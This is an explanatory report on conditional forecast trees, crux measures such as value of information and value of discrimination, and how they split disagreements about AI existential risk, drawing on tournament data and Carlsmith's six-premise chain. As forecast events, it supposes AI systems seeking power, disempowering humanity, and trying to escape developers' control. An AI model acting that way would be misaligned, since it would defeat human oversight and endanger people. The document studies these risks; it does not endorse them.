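# Conditional forecast trees and where debates about AI's future diverge

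## What is a conditional forecast tree, and what is it for?

A conditional forecast tree is a diagram that splits a distant or difficult question into earlier events and attaches probabilities to them. For example, people can estimate how much different events in the next few years would raise or lower the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasting researchers use trees to choose which near-term questions to focus on. They also use them to study disagreement, because two people who fill in the same tree can compare their answers event by event. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gave an early description of the method as part of a plan for a new kind of forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Karger and Tetlock, has since tried the method on risks from AI.

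### The gap in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 89 were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, including AI. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

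Months of argument did little to close this gap. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gave the starting medians as 6% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The difference shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio changed much less, from twelve to about eight. Most of the shift came from the experts, and Karger acknowledged that news during those months might explain it as well as persuasion could. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

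Some of the exchanges made no progress. Karger described experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The organisers had no procedure for noticing when two people were stuck and finding out why.

The two medians don't help with that either. In their written rationales, the teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would be able to kill everyone, whether it would have any incentive to, whether developers would manage to align it, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems. The eightfold gap could come from any one of these disagreements or from a little of each. It could also come from disagreements that aren't about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants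 who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, as one would expect if people differ in how fragile they think the world is.

The forecasts behind the medians also vary widely. A reader's comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's AI extinction forecasts at roughly one in a million and 37%. An outsider can't settle the disagreement by siding with the better forecasters, because a later check in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

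The outsider would be in much the same position after reading two opposed stories. Suppose a worried writer describes a company losing control of an AI system in the 2030s, and a skeptic describes AI spreading slowly through the economy under tightening regulation. The stories differ in dozens of details, but the outsider can't tell from them whether the skeptic thinks a loss of control is almost impossible, or thinks it is quite likely and expects people to recover from it.

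### Reading a small tree

The probabilities in a tree are degrees of belief. Humanity will go through this century once, so a 3% chance of extinction cannot be a frequency that somebody has counted. It expresses how strongly a person believes something: roughly, someone who gives an event 3% regards three cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. (For extinction the ticket would be hard to cash, which is one reason these forecasts are difficult to reward.)

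The *ultimate question*, U, is the distant question that forecasters ultimately care about. Each earlier event in the tree is a *node*, and each node has two *branches*, one for yes and one for no. A *crux*, written c, is a question whose answer would change someone's view of U. The *conditional probability* P(U|c) is the probability of U assuming c happens. Formally, it is the probability that both U and c happen divided by the probability of c.

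A node is only useful if people can later agree on whether the event occurred. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", interpretability being the study of what goes on inside AI models. Two honest people could look at the same research in 2030 and disagree about whether the progress was "major". To *operationalize* the event means to write down a specific test and a date in advance. When that date comes, the question *resolves*, meaning that the test settles it as yes or no.

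Take an invented forecaster, A. Let U be whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and let c be whether, by 2030, an AI system causes an accident that kills at least 50 people. A's tree looks like this:

```
Forecaster A
├── c happens (50%)
│   ├── U happens (30%)             50% × 30% = 15%
│   └── U does not happen (70%)     50% × 70% = 35%
└── c does not happen (50%)
    ├── U happens (10%)             50% × 10% =  5%
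    └── U does not happen (90%)     50% × 90% = 45%
```

Multiplying along a path gives the probability of that whole path, and the four paths add up to 100%. Two of them end in U. Adding those two gives A's overall probability of a catastrophe, a step that mathematicians call the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c) = 15% + 5% = 20%

A's headline number is an average of the numbers on the two branches, weighted by how likely A thinks each branch is, so it has to lie between 10% and 30%. If A gave a headline number of 5% while standing by the rest of the tree, the numbers would contradict each other, and the tree would make the contradiction easy to spot. McCaslin and colleagues put the same information on their links as multipliers. For A, a catastrophe would be 1.5 times as likely as it seems today if the accident happened, and half as likely if it didn't.

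Another forecaster might put 20% on both branches. Their headline forecast would match A's, but the accident would not change their probability of U, so c is not a crux for them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrated this with two longer trees. The first opens with whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. The chance of world economic growth above 15% in a year by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. The other tree opens with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of such growth in that tree is 15% either way, and the probabilities of an AI catastrophe further along are also the same on both sides.

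The tournament unintentionally supplies a real tree with one node. Its organisers asked no conditional questions about extinction caused by AI during the tournament, but they included some in a later survey. One was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation driven by AI. The table combines the survey answers with the probabilities of AGI in Hadshar's companion post on timelines.

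| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Human extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| AI extinction by 2100, tournament forecast of the same respondents | 0.225% | 2% |

The groups differ by a factor of about 1.5 on whether AGI will come by 2070 and by a factor of six on what would follow. Multiplying the probabilities along the yes branch gives 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts. Adopting the experts' probability of AGI by 2070 would raise the superforecasters' figure only to 0.2%, while adopting the experts' view of its dangers instead would raise it to 0.78%. So on these numbers, most of the disagreement is about the consequences of AGI.

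This arithmetic is rough because medians of separate questions may come from different people and need not combine correctly, and because only 23 AI experts answered the survey. It also omits the "no" branch, which may matter because AGI could arrive after 2070 and still cause extinction before 2100. But newer figures also suggest that timing doesn't explain the disagreement about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's forecasting panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI came, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The panel and the definition of AGI differ from those of 2022, so the two surveys' results can't be combined. Still, if the groups remain far apart on extinction,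 different views about whether AGI will arrive this century are very unlikely to be the reason.

### Trees, scenarios and Bayesian networks

A scenario is a narrative of one way the future could unfold. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock sketch one in which the great powers stumble into war in the 2030s, and biological and nuclear weapons, amplified by automated weapons systems, kill at least 600 million people. A narrative like this has an order of events and a mechanism, and a reader can picture it. In a tree, a scenario is a single path. In forecaster A's tree, a story of an accident followed by a catastrophe covers only the 15% path. It leaves out the 5% path, on which the catastrophe comes without an accident, and all the paths that end well. Each added step also makes the whole story less likely. A story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of coming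 true in full.

To cover more possibilities, some authors write a set of scenarios, which are several paths, usually without probabilities. Forecasters can turn such a set into part of a tree by treating each scenario as a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered a slow world, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. To combine these conditional probabilities into an overall one, we would also need to know how likely the experts think each world is, and add a branch for the worlds in between.

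The Bayesian network is at the other end of the scale. It is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. McCaslin and colleagues describe a conditional tree as a simplified Bayesian network, but the tree can require many more probabilities. If every event can depend on all the events before it, a tree with n yes-or-no events ahead of U needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 probabilities, which is three for A's tree, 63 for five events and 2,047 for ten. In a network where each of those ten events, and U itself, depends directly on at most two others, 44 probabilities are enough. However, building such a network takes some statistical training, whereas the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed learned the basics of trees in about ten minutes. They worked with two to five events each, few enough for a tree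 to remain manageable.

The links in any of these diagrams need not be causal. A branch records what an event would indicate, as a falling barometer indicates a storm without causing it. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causes, and did not ask interviewees whether they had causes in mind. Experts did argue that fast progress itself raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But a world of rapid progress might also have lax regulation, which could explain some of the difference between the 2% and the 10%. The eight percentage points therefore should not be treated as the amount by which a slowdown would reduce the risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a similar point about carbon taxes. If governments adopt a steep tax only after Florida is under water, it will look ineffective even if it works well.

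### What "better than a scenario" could mean

The main question in this report is whether conditional forecast trees can show where debates about AI's future diverge, and whether they do so better than single scenarios. "Better" could mean that trees help people find their disagreement more often, for example by showing that they disagree about what AGI would do but hardly at all about whether it is coming. It could also mean that trees help them measure the disagreement, such as how much of an eightfold gap between their forecasts one event accounts for. Or it could mean that trees help them resolve it, which requires events that happen soon enough to observe and people who then change their minds as they said they would.

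Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Two people may work out exactly where they disagree and find that it is about the world after 2070, which they could learn little about from any event in the next five years. A tree also contains only the nodes somebody thought to include, so a good story could still bring out a disagreement that nobody had turned into a question.

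## What is a crux, and how is its importance measured?

Anyone building a tree has far more events to choose from than a diagram can hold, so they need to know which ones matter. The obvious test is whether an event would change somebody's mind. Double crux, a method for handling disagreements in conversation, uses almost exactly this test. Forecasters have had to adapt it because they hold their beliefs in degrees and often change them by only a few percentage points at a time.

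### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, has taught double crux as a remedy for arguments in which two people keep repeating their conclusions. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017), written for the public by a CFAR instructor, describes the method as a search for a second statement that the two people also disagree about and on which both of their views depend.

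In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They first define their terms and find specific cases, since this resolves some disagreements. Each person then lists, alone, the beliefs that their view depends on, and they compare lists to find a statement B that they also disagree about. The supporter of uniforms must be willing to give up the policy if B is false, and the opponent must be willing to accept it if B is true. Here B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Both imagine learning that they were wrong about B and check whether they really would change their minds about uniforms. If they would, they can look for evidence about B. If B is still too vague to investigate, they repeat the search to find a statement C that their views on B depend on.

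CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone has checked whether it is true. The later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, describes the goal as agreement on the same if-then statements, such as "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them" and "if they don't, schools shouldn't." The method is also meant to save effort. People who want to win an argument have a reason to hide which of their beliefs the rest depend on, so their opponents waste time attacking points that don't matter. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs best and can tell the other which ones matter.

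There is little evidence on how well this works. At CFAR's workshops, pairs of participants spent about 20 minutes trying the method on a real disagreement and then filled in a short form. Dan, a CFAR staff member, reported the answers of 124 people. About half (49%) said they had found a double crux. The average rating for the value of the conversation was 7.82 out of 10, with 8.08 among those who reported one and 7.56 among the rest. This difference is small and could mean only that pairs with easier disagreements had better conversations. The participants had also chosen to attend, they were rating their own performance, and there was no comparison group. The form had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind.

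Sabien acknowledged in the handbook that nobody had yet studied the technique formally. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposed an experiment in which strangers who disagree about a factual question would talk for at least half an hour. Beforehand, they would receive either no instructions, general advice on productive disagreement, or a short course in double crux. They would state their probabilities before and after the conversation, and the experimenter would measure how far each person had moved towards the right answer and how far the two had moved towards each other. It is useful to measure both because people can converge on something false. The proposal includes no results.

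The closest thing to a controlled test used language models instead of people. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 620 cases in which two models disagreed on a difficult multiple-choice question and one of them was right. In one condition, the models defended their answers for five rounds. In the other, which drew on double crux, each model looked for the crux of the dispute in every round and could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and chose an answer. It was right 62.1% of the time after the search for cruxes and 49.2% of the time after the debate.

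This result supports cruxes less than it appears to. The debating models had to stick to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of finding a crux from the benefit of being free to concede. The stronger model in each pair was also right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, slightly more often than the whole procedure. The models that were free to concede agreed in at least 96% of cases, often on the wrong answer, and the judge nearly always followed them.

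### Why forecasters need degrees

CFAR's rule is "if B, then A" together with "if not B, then not A". Taken strictly, this means that A and B are either both true or both false, so anyone who accepts the rule must give them the same probability. In the notation of trees, with U for A and c for B, P(U|c) would be 100% and P(U|not c) would be 0%. It is hard to think of any event before 2030 that would settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

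A looser reading, that a crux only has to change which side someone is on, doesn't work either. We can see why by comparing forecaster A, whose tree appeared in the previous section, with a second invented forecaster, B. The crux c is again whether an AI system causes an accident that kills at least 50 people by 2030, and U is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
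|---|---|---|
| Probability of c | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of U if c happens | 30% | 6% |
| Probability of U if c does not happen | 10% | 1% |
| Overall probability of U | 20% | 2% |

A thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as B does, and hearing about the accident would triple B's estimate. Yes-or-no answers would reveal neither the disagreement nor the crux, because A and B would each say that AI probably won't cause a catastrophe, both before and after they heard about it.

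CFAR's instructions allow for some of this. Two people who give the same claim 60% and 90% count as disagreeing, but the rule for cruxes doesn't specify how far either should move after learning whether B is true. A view may also rest on many reasons, none of which would overturn it alone. CFAR advises someone with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, to say so and carry on however seems best. That is sensible in a conversation, but a forecaster choosing among 75 possible questions needs a score for each one.

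### Value of information

The score that forecasting researchers have adopted is the *value of information*, or VOI. It depends on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an event with probability p, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Entropy falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%, because the outcome becomes more certain. A's probability of 20% has an entropy of 0.722 bits, and B's 2% has an entropy of 0.141 bits.

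VOI is a person's entropy today minus the entropy they expect to have once c resolves:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models find cruxes, uses this form. If the accident happens, A's probability of a catastrophe becomes 30%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. If it doesn't, the probability becomes 10%, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. A considers the two outcomes equally likely, so the expected entropy is 0.675 bits, and the VOI is 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits.

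The accident would leave A more uncertain than before, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 20% is. A would still have learned something from it. For this reason it helps to have another way of writing VOI, one that measures how far a belief moves instead of how certain it becomes. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. If a person's probability of U moves from p to r, the divergence is

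KL(r‖p) = r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

It is zero if the probability doesn't change and positive otherwise. For A, it is 0.041 bits if the accident happens and 0.053 bits if it doesn't. The average is 0.047 bits, the same as before.

The two methods always agree, and the proof is short. Expanding the logarithms in the formula gives

KL(r‖p) = −H(r) − r log₂ p − (1 − r) log₂(1 − p)

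We then average this over the two answers to c, weighting each by its probability. By the law of total probability, r averages to p, the person's present forecast, so the last two terms average to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is H(p). The full average is therefore H(p) minus the expected entropy, which is the definition of VOI.

The equality holds only for the average. McCaslin and colleagues incorrectly state it for a single answer. If the accident happens, for example, the divergence is 0.041 bits, but A's entropy rises by 0.159 bits instead of falling by 0.041. Dai and colleagues prefer the divergence when they estimate VOI from market prices, partly because it is never negative.

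VOI can also be interpreted as the expected improvement in a forecaster's score. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. If A could learn whether the accident happened before forecasting U, A's expected score would rise by 0.047 bits.

A question about a dramatic event can still have a VOI of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code from its study of skeptics and worried experts, includes forecasts from a participant with the alias Eve, who gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eve also gave a 15% probability that, before 2030, AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. When asked to assume that both had happened,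 Eve still put the probability of extinction at 3%.

Eve gave only three numbers, P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), because P(U|not c) follows from them. For A, P(U|not c) is (20% − 50% × 30%) / 50% = 10%. This saves participants some work, but a careless answer to any of the three questions also distorts the fourth number.

### Percent of maximum

A VOI of 0.047 bits is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to compare it with the largest possible VOI. The most informative thing anyone could learn about U is the answer to U itself, which would reduce their entropy to zero. The largest possible VOI is therefore H(P(U)), and the *percent of maximum*, or POM, is VOI divided by that. A's POM VOI is 0.047 / 0.722, or about 6.5%, so learning whether the accident happened would be about a fifteenth as informative to A as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A strict double crux would score 100%. The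 invented accident is still a strong question compared with real ones, since the best question in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison averaged 6.3%.

B's VOI is 0.011 bits, about a quarter of A's. But B has only 0.141 bits of uncertainty to begin with, so its POM VOI is 8%, which is higher than A's.

McCaslin and colleagues introduced the percentage because people who are nearly certain can't expect to learn much, so without it every question would look nearly worthless to a confident skeptic. In their example, a forecaster called Adeeb has a P(U) of one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise his probability to 0.1%, because if he thought such news was more likely, his present forecast would have to be above one in a million.

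The correction also hides how far each person's forecast would move. On average, the answer to c would move A's probability by 10 percentage points and B's by 1.6. Dai and colleagues list absolute change in belief as one alternative to VOI, and note that different measures can rank the same questions differently. POM VOI is a reasonable guide to which questions a given person would find most informative, but a poor guide to whose forecast will move most. Someone who wants to know whether the answer would affect a policy should probably look at the change in percentage points as well.

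### Red flags and likelihood ratios

A *red flag* is a very unlikely event that would be shocking if it happened. Suppose A gives a 0.1% chance that an AI system will seize control of a country's nuclear weapons by 2030, and would raise the probability of a catastrophe to 90% if it did. The seizure would be a far bigger shock than the accident, but its POM VOI is only about 0.23%, compared with 6.5%.

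The score is low because VOI is an average over both answers. If the red flag appears, A learns 1.65 bits, which is more than A's entire uncertainty about U today. But A sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of that. If the red flag doesn't appear, A's probability of a catastrophe falls from 20% to 19.93%, so A learns almost nothing. The red flag would have to be about 2.7% likely to have the same VOI as the accident.

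The *likelihood ratio* gives the opposite ranking. It compares how probable c is in worlds where U happens with how probable it is in worlds where U doesn't:

likelihood ratio = P(c|U) / P(c|not U)

The ratio is also the factor by which the odds of U are multiplied when c happens. The accident takes A's odds from 1:4 to 3:7, a ratio of about 1.7. The red flag takes them from 1:4 to 9:1, a ratio of 36. A forecaster who ranked questions by this ratio would put the red flag far ahead. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose VOI instead in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. According to Dai and colleagues, they did so because likelihood ratios don't account for how likely c is to happen.

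Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. VOI helps a forecaster decide which questions to spend time on, because it reflects how much they can expect to learn. Once the event has happened, the likelihood ratio is more useful for judging how seriously to take it. A government building an early warning system for AI would be foolish to leave out the nuclear weapons question because of its low VOI, especially if watching for the event takes little effort.

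The score of a red flag also depends heavily on a small probability that is hard to judge. If A had said 1% instead of 0.1%, the POM VOI would have been ten times as high. One remedy is to ask about several red flags at once. McCaslin and colleagues suggest joining conditions with "or" when each would be a strong signal but would miss too many relevant cases by itself. Thirty mutually exclusive events like the nuclear one would have a combined probability of 3%, and asking whether any of them will happen would have a POM VOI of about 7%. However, a "yes" wouldn't show which of the thirty had happened.

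### Value of discrimination

VOI describes one person at a time. To find out whether the answer to c would reduce the disagreement between A and B, we need to measure how far apart they are now and how far apart they would be afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues call the difference between these two distances the *value of discrimination*, or VOD.

They measure disagreement with the same divergence as before. Since nobody knows which forecaster is right, they add the divergence of A's view from B's to the divergence of B's from A's. For two probabilities a and b, the sum simplifies to

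D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

Disagreement depends on both the gap in percentage points and the ratio between the odds. A one-point gap counts for much more between 0.01% and 1.01% than between 50% and 51%, where it counts for very little.

| | A's probability of U | B's probability of U | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Disagreement in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 2% | 18 | 12.3 | 0.651 |
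| If c happens | 30% | 6% | 24 | 6.7 | 0.659 |
| If c does not happen | 10% | 1% | 9 | 11.0 | 0.311 |

To find the expected disagreement, we weight the last two rows by the probability of c, which A puts at 50% and B at 20%. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two forecasts using the *geometric mean of odds*. A's odds on the accident are 1 (one to one) and B's are 0.25 (one to four). The square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5, or odds of one to two, which is a probability of one third. A plain average would give 35%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters more when someone is very confident. If B had given the accident 0.1%, the plain average would have been 25% and the geometric method would have given 3%.

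The expected disagreement is ⅓ × 0.659 + ⅔ × 0.311 = 0.427 bits. The VOD is today's disagreement minus this, or 0.223 bits. An answer could at most remove all of today's disagreement, which is 0.651 bits, so the POM VOD is 0.223 / 0.651, or about 34%.

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a *convergent crux* if its VOD is positive and a *divergent crux* if its VOD is negative, meaning that the answer would be expected to push two people further apart. The accident is a convergent crux for A and B, but all of the convergence comes from the branch where it doesn't happen. After five years without a serious accident, A's forecast would have fallen by ten points, and the gap would have halved. If the accident does happen, both become more worried and, by this measure, end up very slightly further apart than they are today.

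The 34% is also a compromise that neither forecaster would give. The expected reduction is 25% using A's probability for the accident and 41% using B's. B expects a larger reduction because B thinks the accident probably won't happen, in which case most of the change will be in A's forecast.

### Splitting the gap

VOD measures how much of a disagreement c is likely to remove, but it doesn't explain why the disagreement exists. A and B may differ because they disagree about whether c will happen or about what it would mean. The previous section approached this by letting one side adopt the other's numbers, and A and B can do the same.

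If B adopts A's 50% for the accident and keeps everything else, B's probability of a catastrophe rises 1.5 points, from 2% to 3.5%. If A adopts B's 20% instead, A's probability falls 6 points, from 20% to 14%. The results differ because A's probability of a catastrophe depends much more on whether the accident happens than B's does. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a solution to this problem for comparing rates between two populations. Here it amounts to averaging the two changes, so disagreement about whether the accident will happen accounts for 3.75 points of the 18-point gap between A and B.

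The forecasters can also swap their conditional probabilities and keep their own views on the accident. B then goes up by 12 points and A comes down by 16.5, which averages 14.25. The two parts add up to exactly 18:

- 3.75 points come from whether the accident will happen.
- 14.25 points come from what the accident or its absence would mean. Of these, 8.4 belong to the branch on which it happens and 5.85 to the branch on which it doesn't.

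Therefore, if A and B agreed on the chance of an accident, about four fifths of the gap between their forecasts would remain. They would do better to discuss why A thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if no accident occurs, while B thinks it is 1%.

By the same calculation, roughly 23% of the difference along the yes branch in the 2022 tournament's AGI medians comes from the probability of AGI by 2070, and roughly 77% comes from what would follow.

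This split depends on the event chosen for the node, so the 18 points would have divided differently if the event had been a treaty instead of an accident. The larger part, 14.25 points, may also reflect disagreements that aren't about the event itself. For instance, it would include any difference in how fragile A and B think civilisation is, because that affects their probabilities on both branches.

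### Learning without converging

The split also shows how much c can be expected to narrow the disagreement. Once 2030 comes, A and B will know whether the accident happened, but they will still disagree about what it means. If we take the probability of the accident to be 35%, the average of their two forecasts, the expected gap after c resolves is 35% × 24 + 65% × 9 = 14.25 points. This is exactly the part of the gap that comes from the conditional probabilities. A and B should therefore expect the gap to shrink by only the other 3.75 points, which come from their disagreement about whether c will happen.

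This comes to 21% of the gap in points, less than the 34% POM VOD, mainly because VOD also counts narrowing in the ratio between the two probabilities. If the accident happens, the gap widens from 18 points to 24, but the ratio of A's probability to B's falls from ten to five.

It follows that if two people agree on how likely c is, they should not expect the answer to bring them closer. Suppose A and B both think there is a 50% chance that, by 2030, a developer will catch a powerful AI system trying to escape its control and stop it in time. A would take this as evidence that AI systems will try to escape, and would go from 20% to 30% if it happened, or down to 10% if it didn't. B would take it as evidence that safeguards work, and would go from 2% down to 0.5% if it happened, or up to 3.5% if it didn't.

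This question is about as informative as the one about the accident, with a POM VOI of 6.5% for A and 6.6% for B. But the gap between their forecasts grows to 29.5 points (30% versus 0.5%) if the developer catches the system, and shrinks to 6.5 points if not. The average gap is 18 points, the same as today. VOD also takes into account the large ratio between 30% and 0.5%, and by that measure the question is a strongly divergent crux, with a POM VOD of −53%.

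The forecasters don't have to react in opposite directions for this to happen. Suppose both gave the original accident a 50% chance, and B's probability would go to 3% or 1% while A's would go to 30% or 10%, with both moving in the same direction. The expected gap would again be 18 points, and the VOD would be slightly negative. Nobody who follows the rules of probability expects their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so if A and B assign the same P(c), the average difference between their forecasts can't change either. VOD can't be positive in that case because the measure of disagreement is convex, which means that a widening on one branch adds at least as much disagreement as an equal narrowing on the other removes.

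A question may also be informative to only one of the two people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the questions most informative to the skeptics were largely different from those most informative to the concerned group, so investigating one group's uncertainties often wouldn't persuade the other. Someone who ranks questions by VOI alone can easily end up with questions that are all worth asking but would do little to reduce the disagreement.

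To find a convergent crux, then, two people need an event to which they assign different probabilities. Double crux has a simple version of this requirement, since partners must disagree about B as well as A. The requirement is hard to meet in debates about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. When the two sides agree on an event's probability, they can't expect its outcome to narrow their disagreement, however much each would learn from it.

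## What emerges when several people fill in the same chain of probabilities?

The simplest conditional forecast tree is a chain. At each step, the yes branch leads to the next step and the no branch ends the chain, so the answer to the ultimate question is yes only if every step happens. Each person who fills in a chain multiplies the conditional probabilities along a single path, so several people's answers are easy to compare. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a well-known chain about AI risk while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and more than 30 people have since filled it in with their own probabilities.

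### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people build very capable systems, lose control of them and never regain it. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, so it need not involve extinction.

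The chain is about "APS" systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each premise assumes the ones before it:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
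2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
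6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report doesn't give revised numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised.

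He also warned readers not to rely on the 5%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Splitting the difference between two reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft, and twelve of them let it publish their probabilities. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, from 0.00002% by the philosopher David Thorstad to more than 77% by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

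A chain makes it simple to divide up such a gap. If person A's answers are a₁ to a₆ and person B's are b₁ to b₆, the ratio of their overall estimates is the product of the six ratios a₁/b₁ to a₆/b₆. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(P_A / P_B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(a₆/b₆)

Here are the answers of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. The last column uses base-2 logarithms, so its units are doublings.

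| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.6 | 1.36 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 2.32 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Product | 43.5% | 0.4% | 108 | 6.75 |

Alignment difficulty accounts for about a third of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, disempowerment for a quarter and timelines for a fifth. They hardly differ on incentives. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, while Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard and society's response to be inadequate.

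When we split the disagreement between forecasters A and B in the previous section, the result depended on whose numbers we started from, so we had to average two answers. In a chain, each premise contributes the same factor whichever forecaster we start from. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's answer on alignment, his estimate would rise fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%, and if Kokotajlo adopted Garfinkel's, his would fall fivefold, from 43.5% to 8.7%. But Garfinkel's estimate would change by only about 1.6 percentage points, while Kokotajlo's would change by about 35.

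People with almost the same overall estimate can also disagree with Kokotajlo for different reasons. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave 0.5%, close to Garfinkel's 0.4%. But differing estimates for disempowerment account for 35% of the gap between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, and those for alignment difficulty account for only 14%. Aschenbrenner thought people would usually be able to correct a misbehaving system, partly because other AI systems would help them. Kokotajlo would do well to discuss training methods with Garfinkel and recovery from accidents with Aschenbrenner.

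Two reviewers gave the same overall estimate of 2% but disagreed sharply about individual steps. The philosopher David Wallace put timelines at 10% and high-impact failures at 95%, while an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team put timelines at 90% and high-impact failures at 10%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's overall estimate should rise to about 20%, while the engineer's would barely move. In the previous section's terms, timelines are a divergent crux for them.

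### The superforecasters' answers

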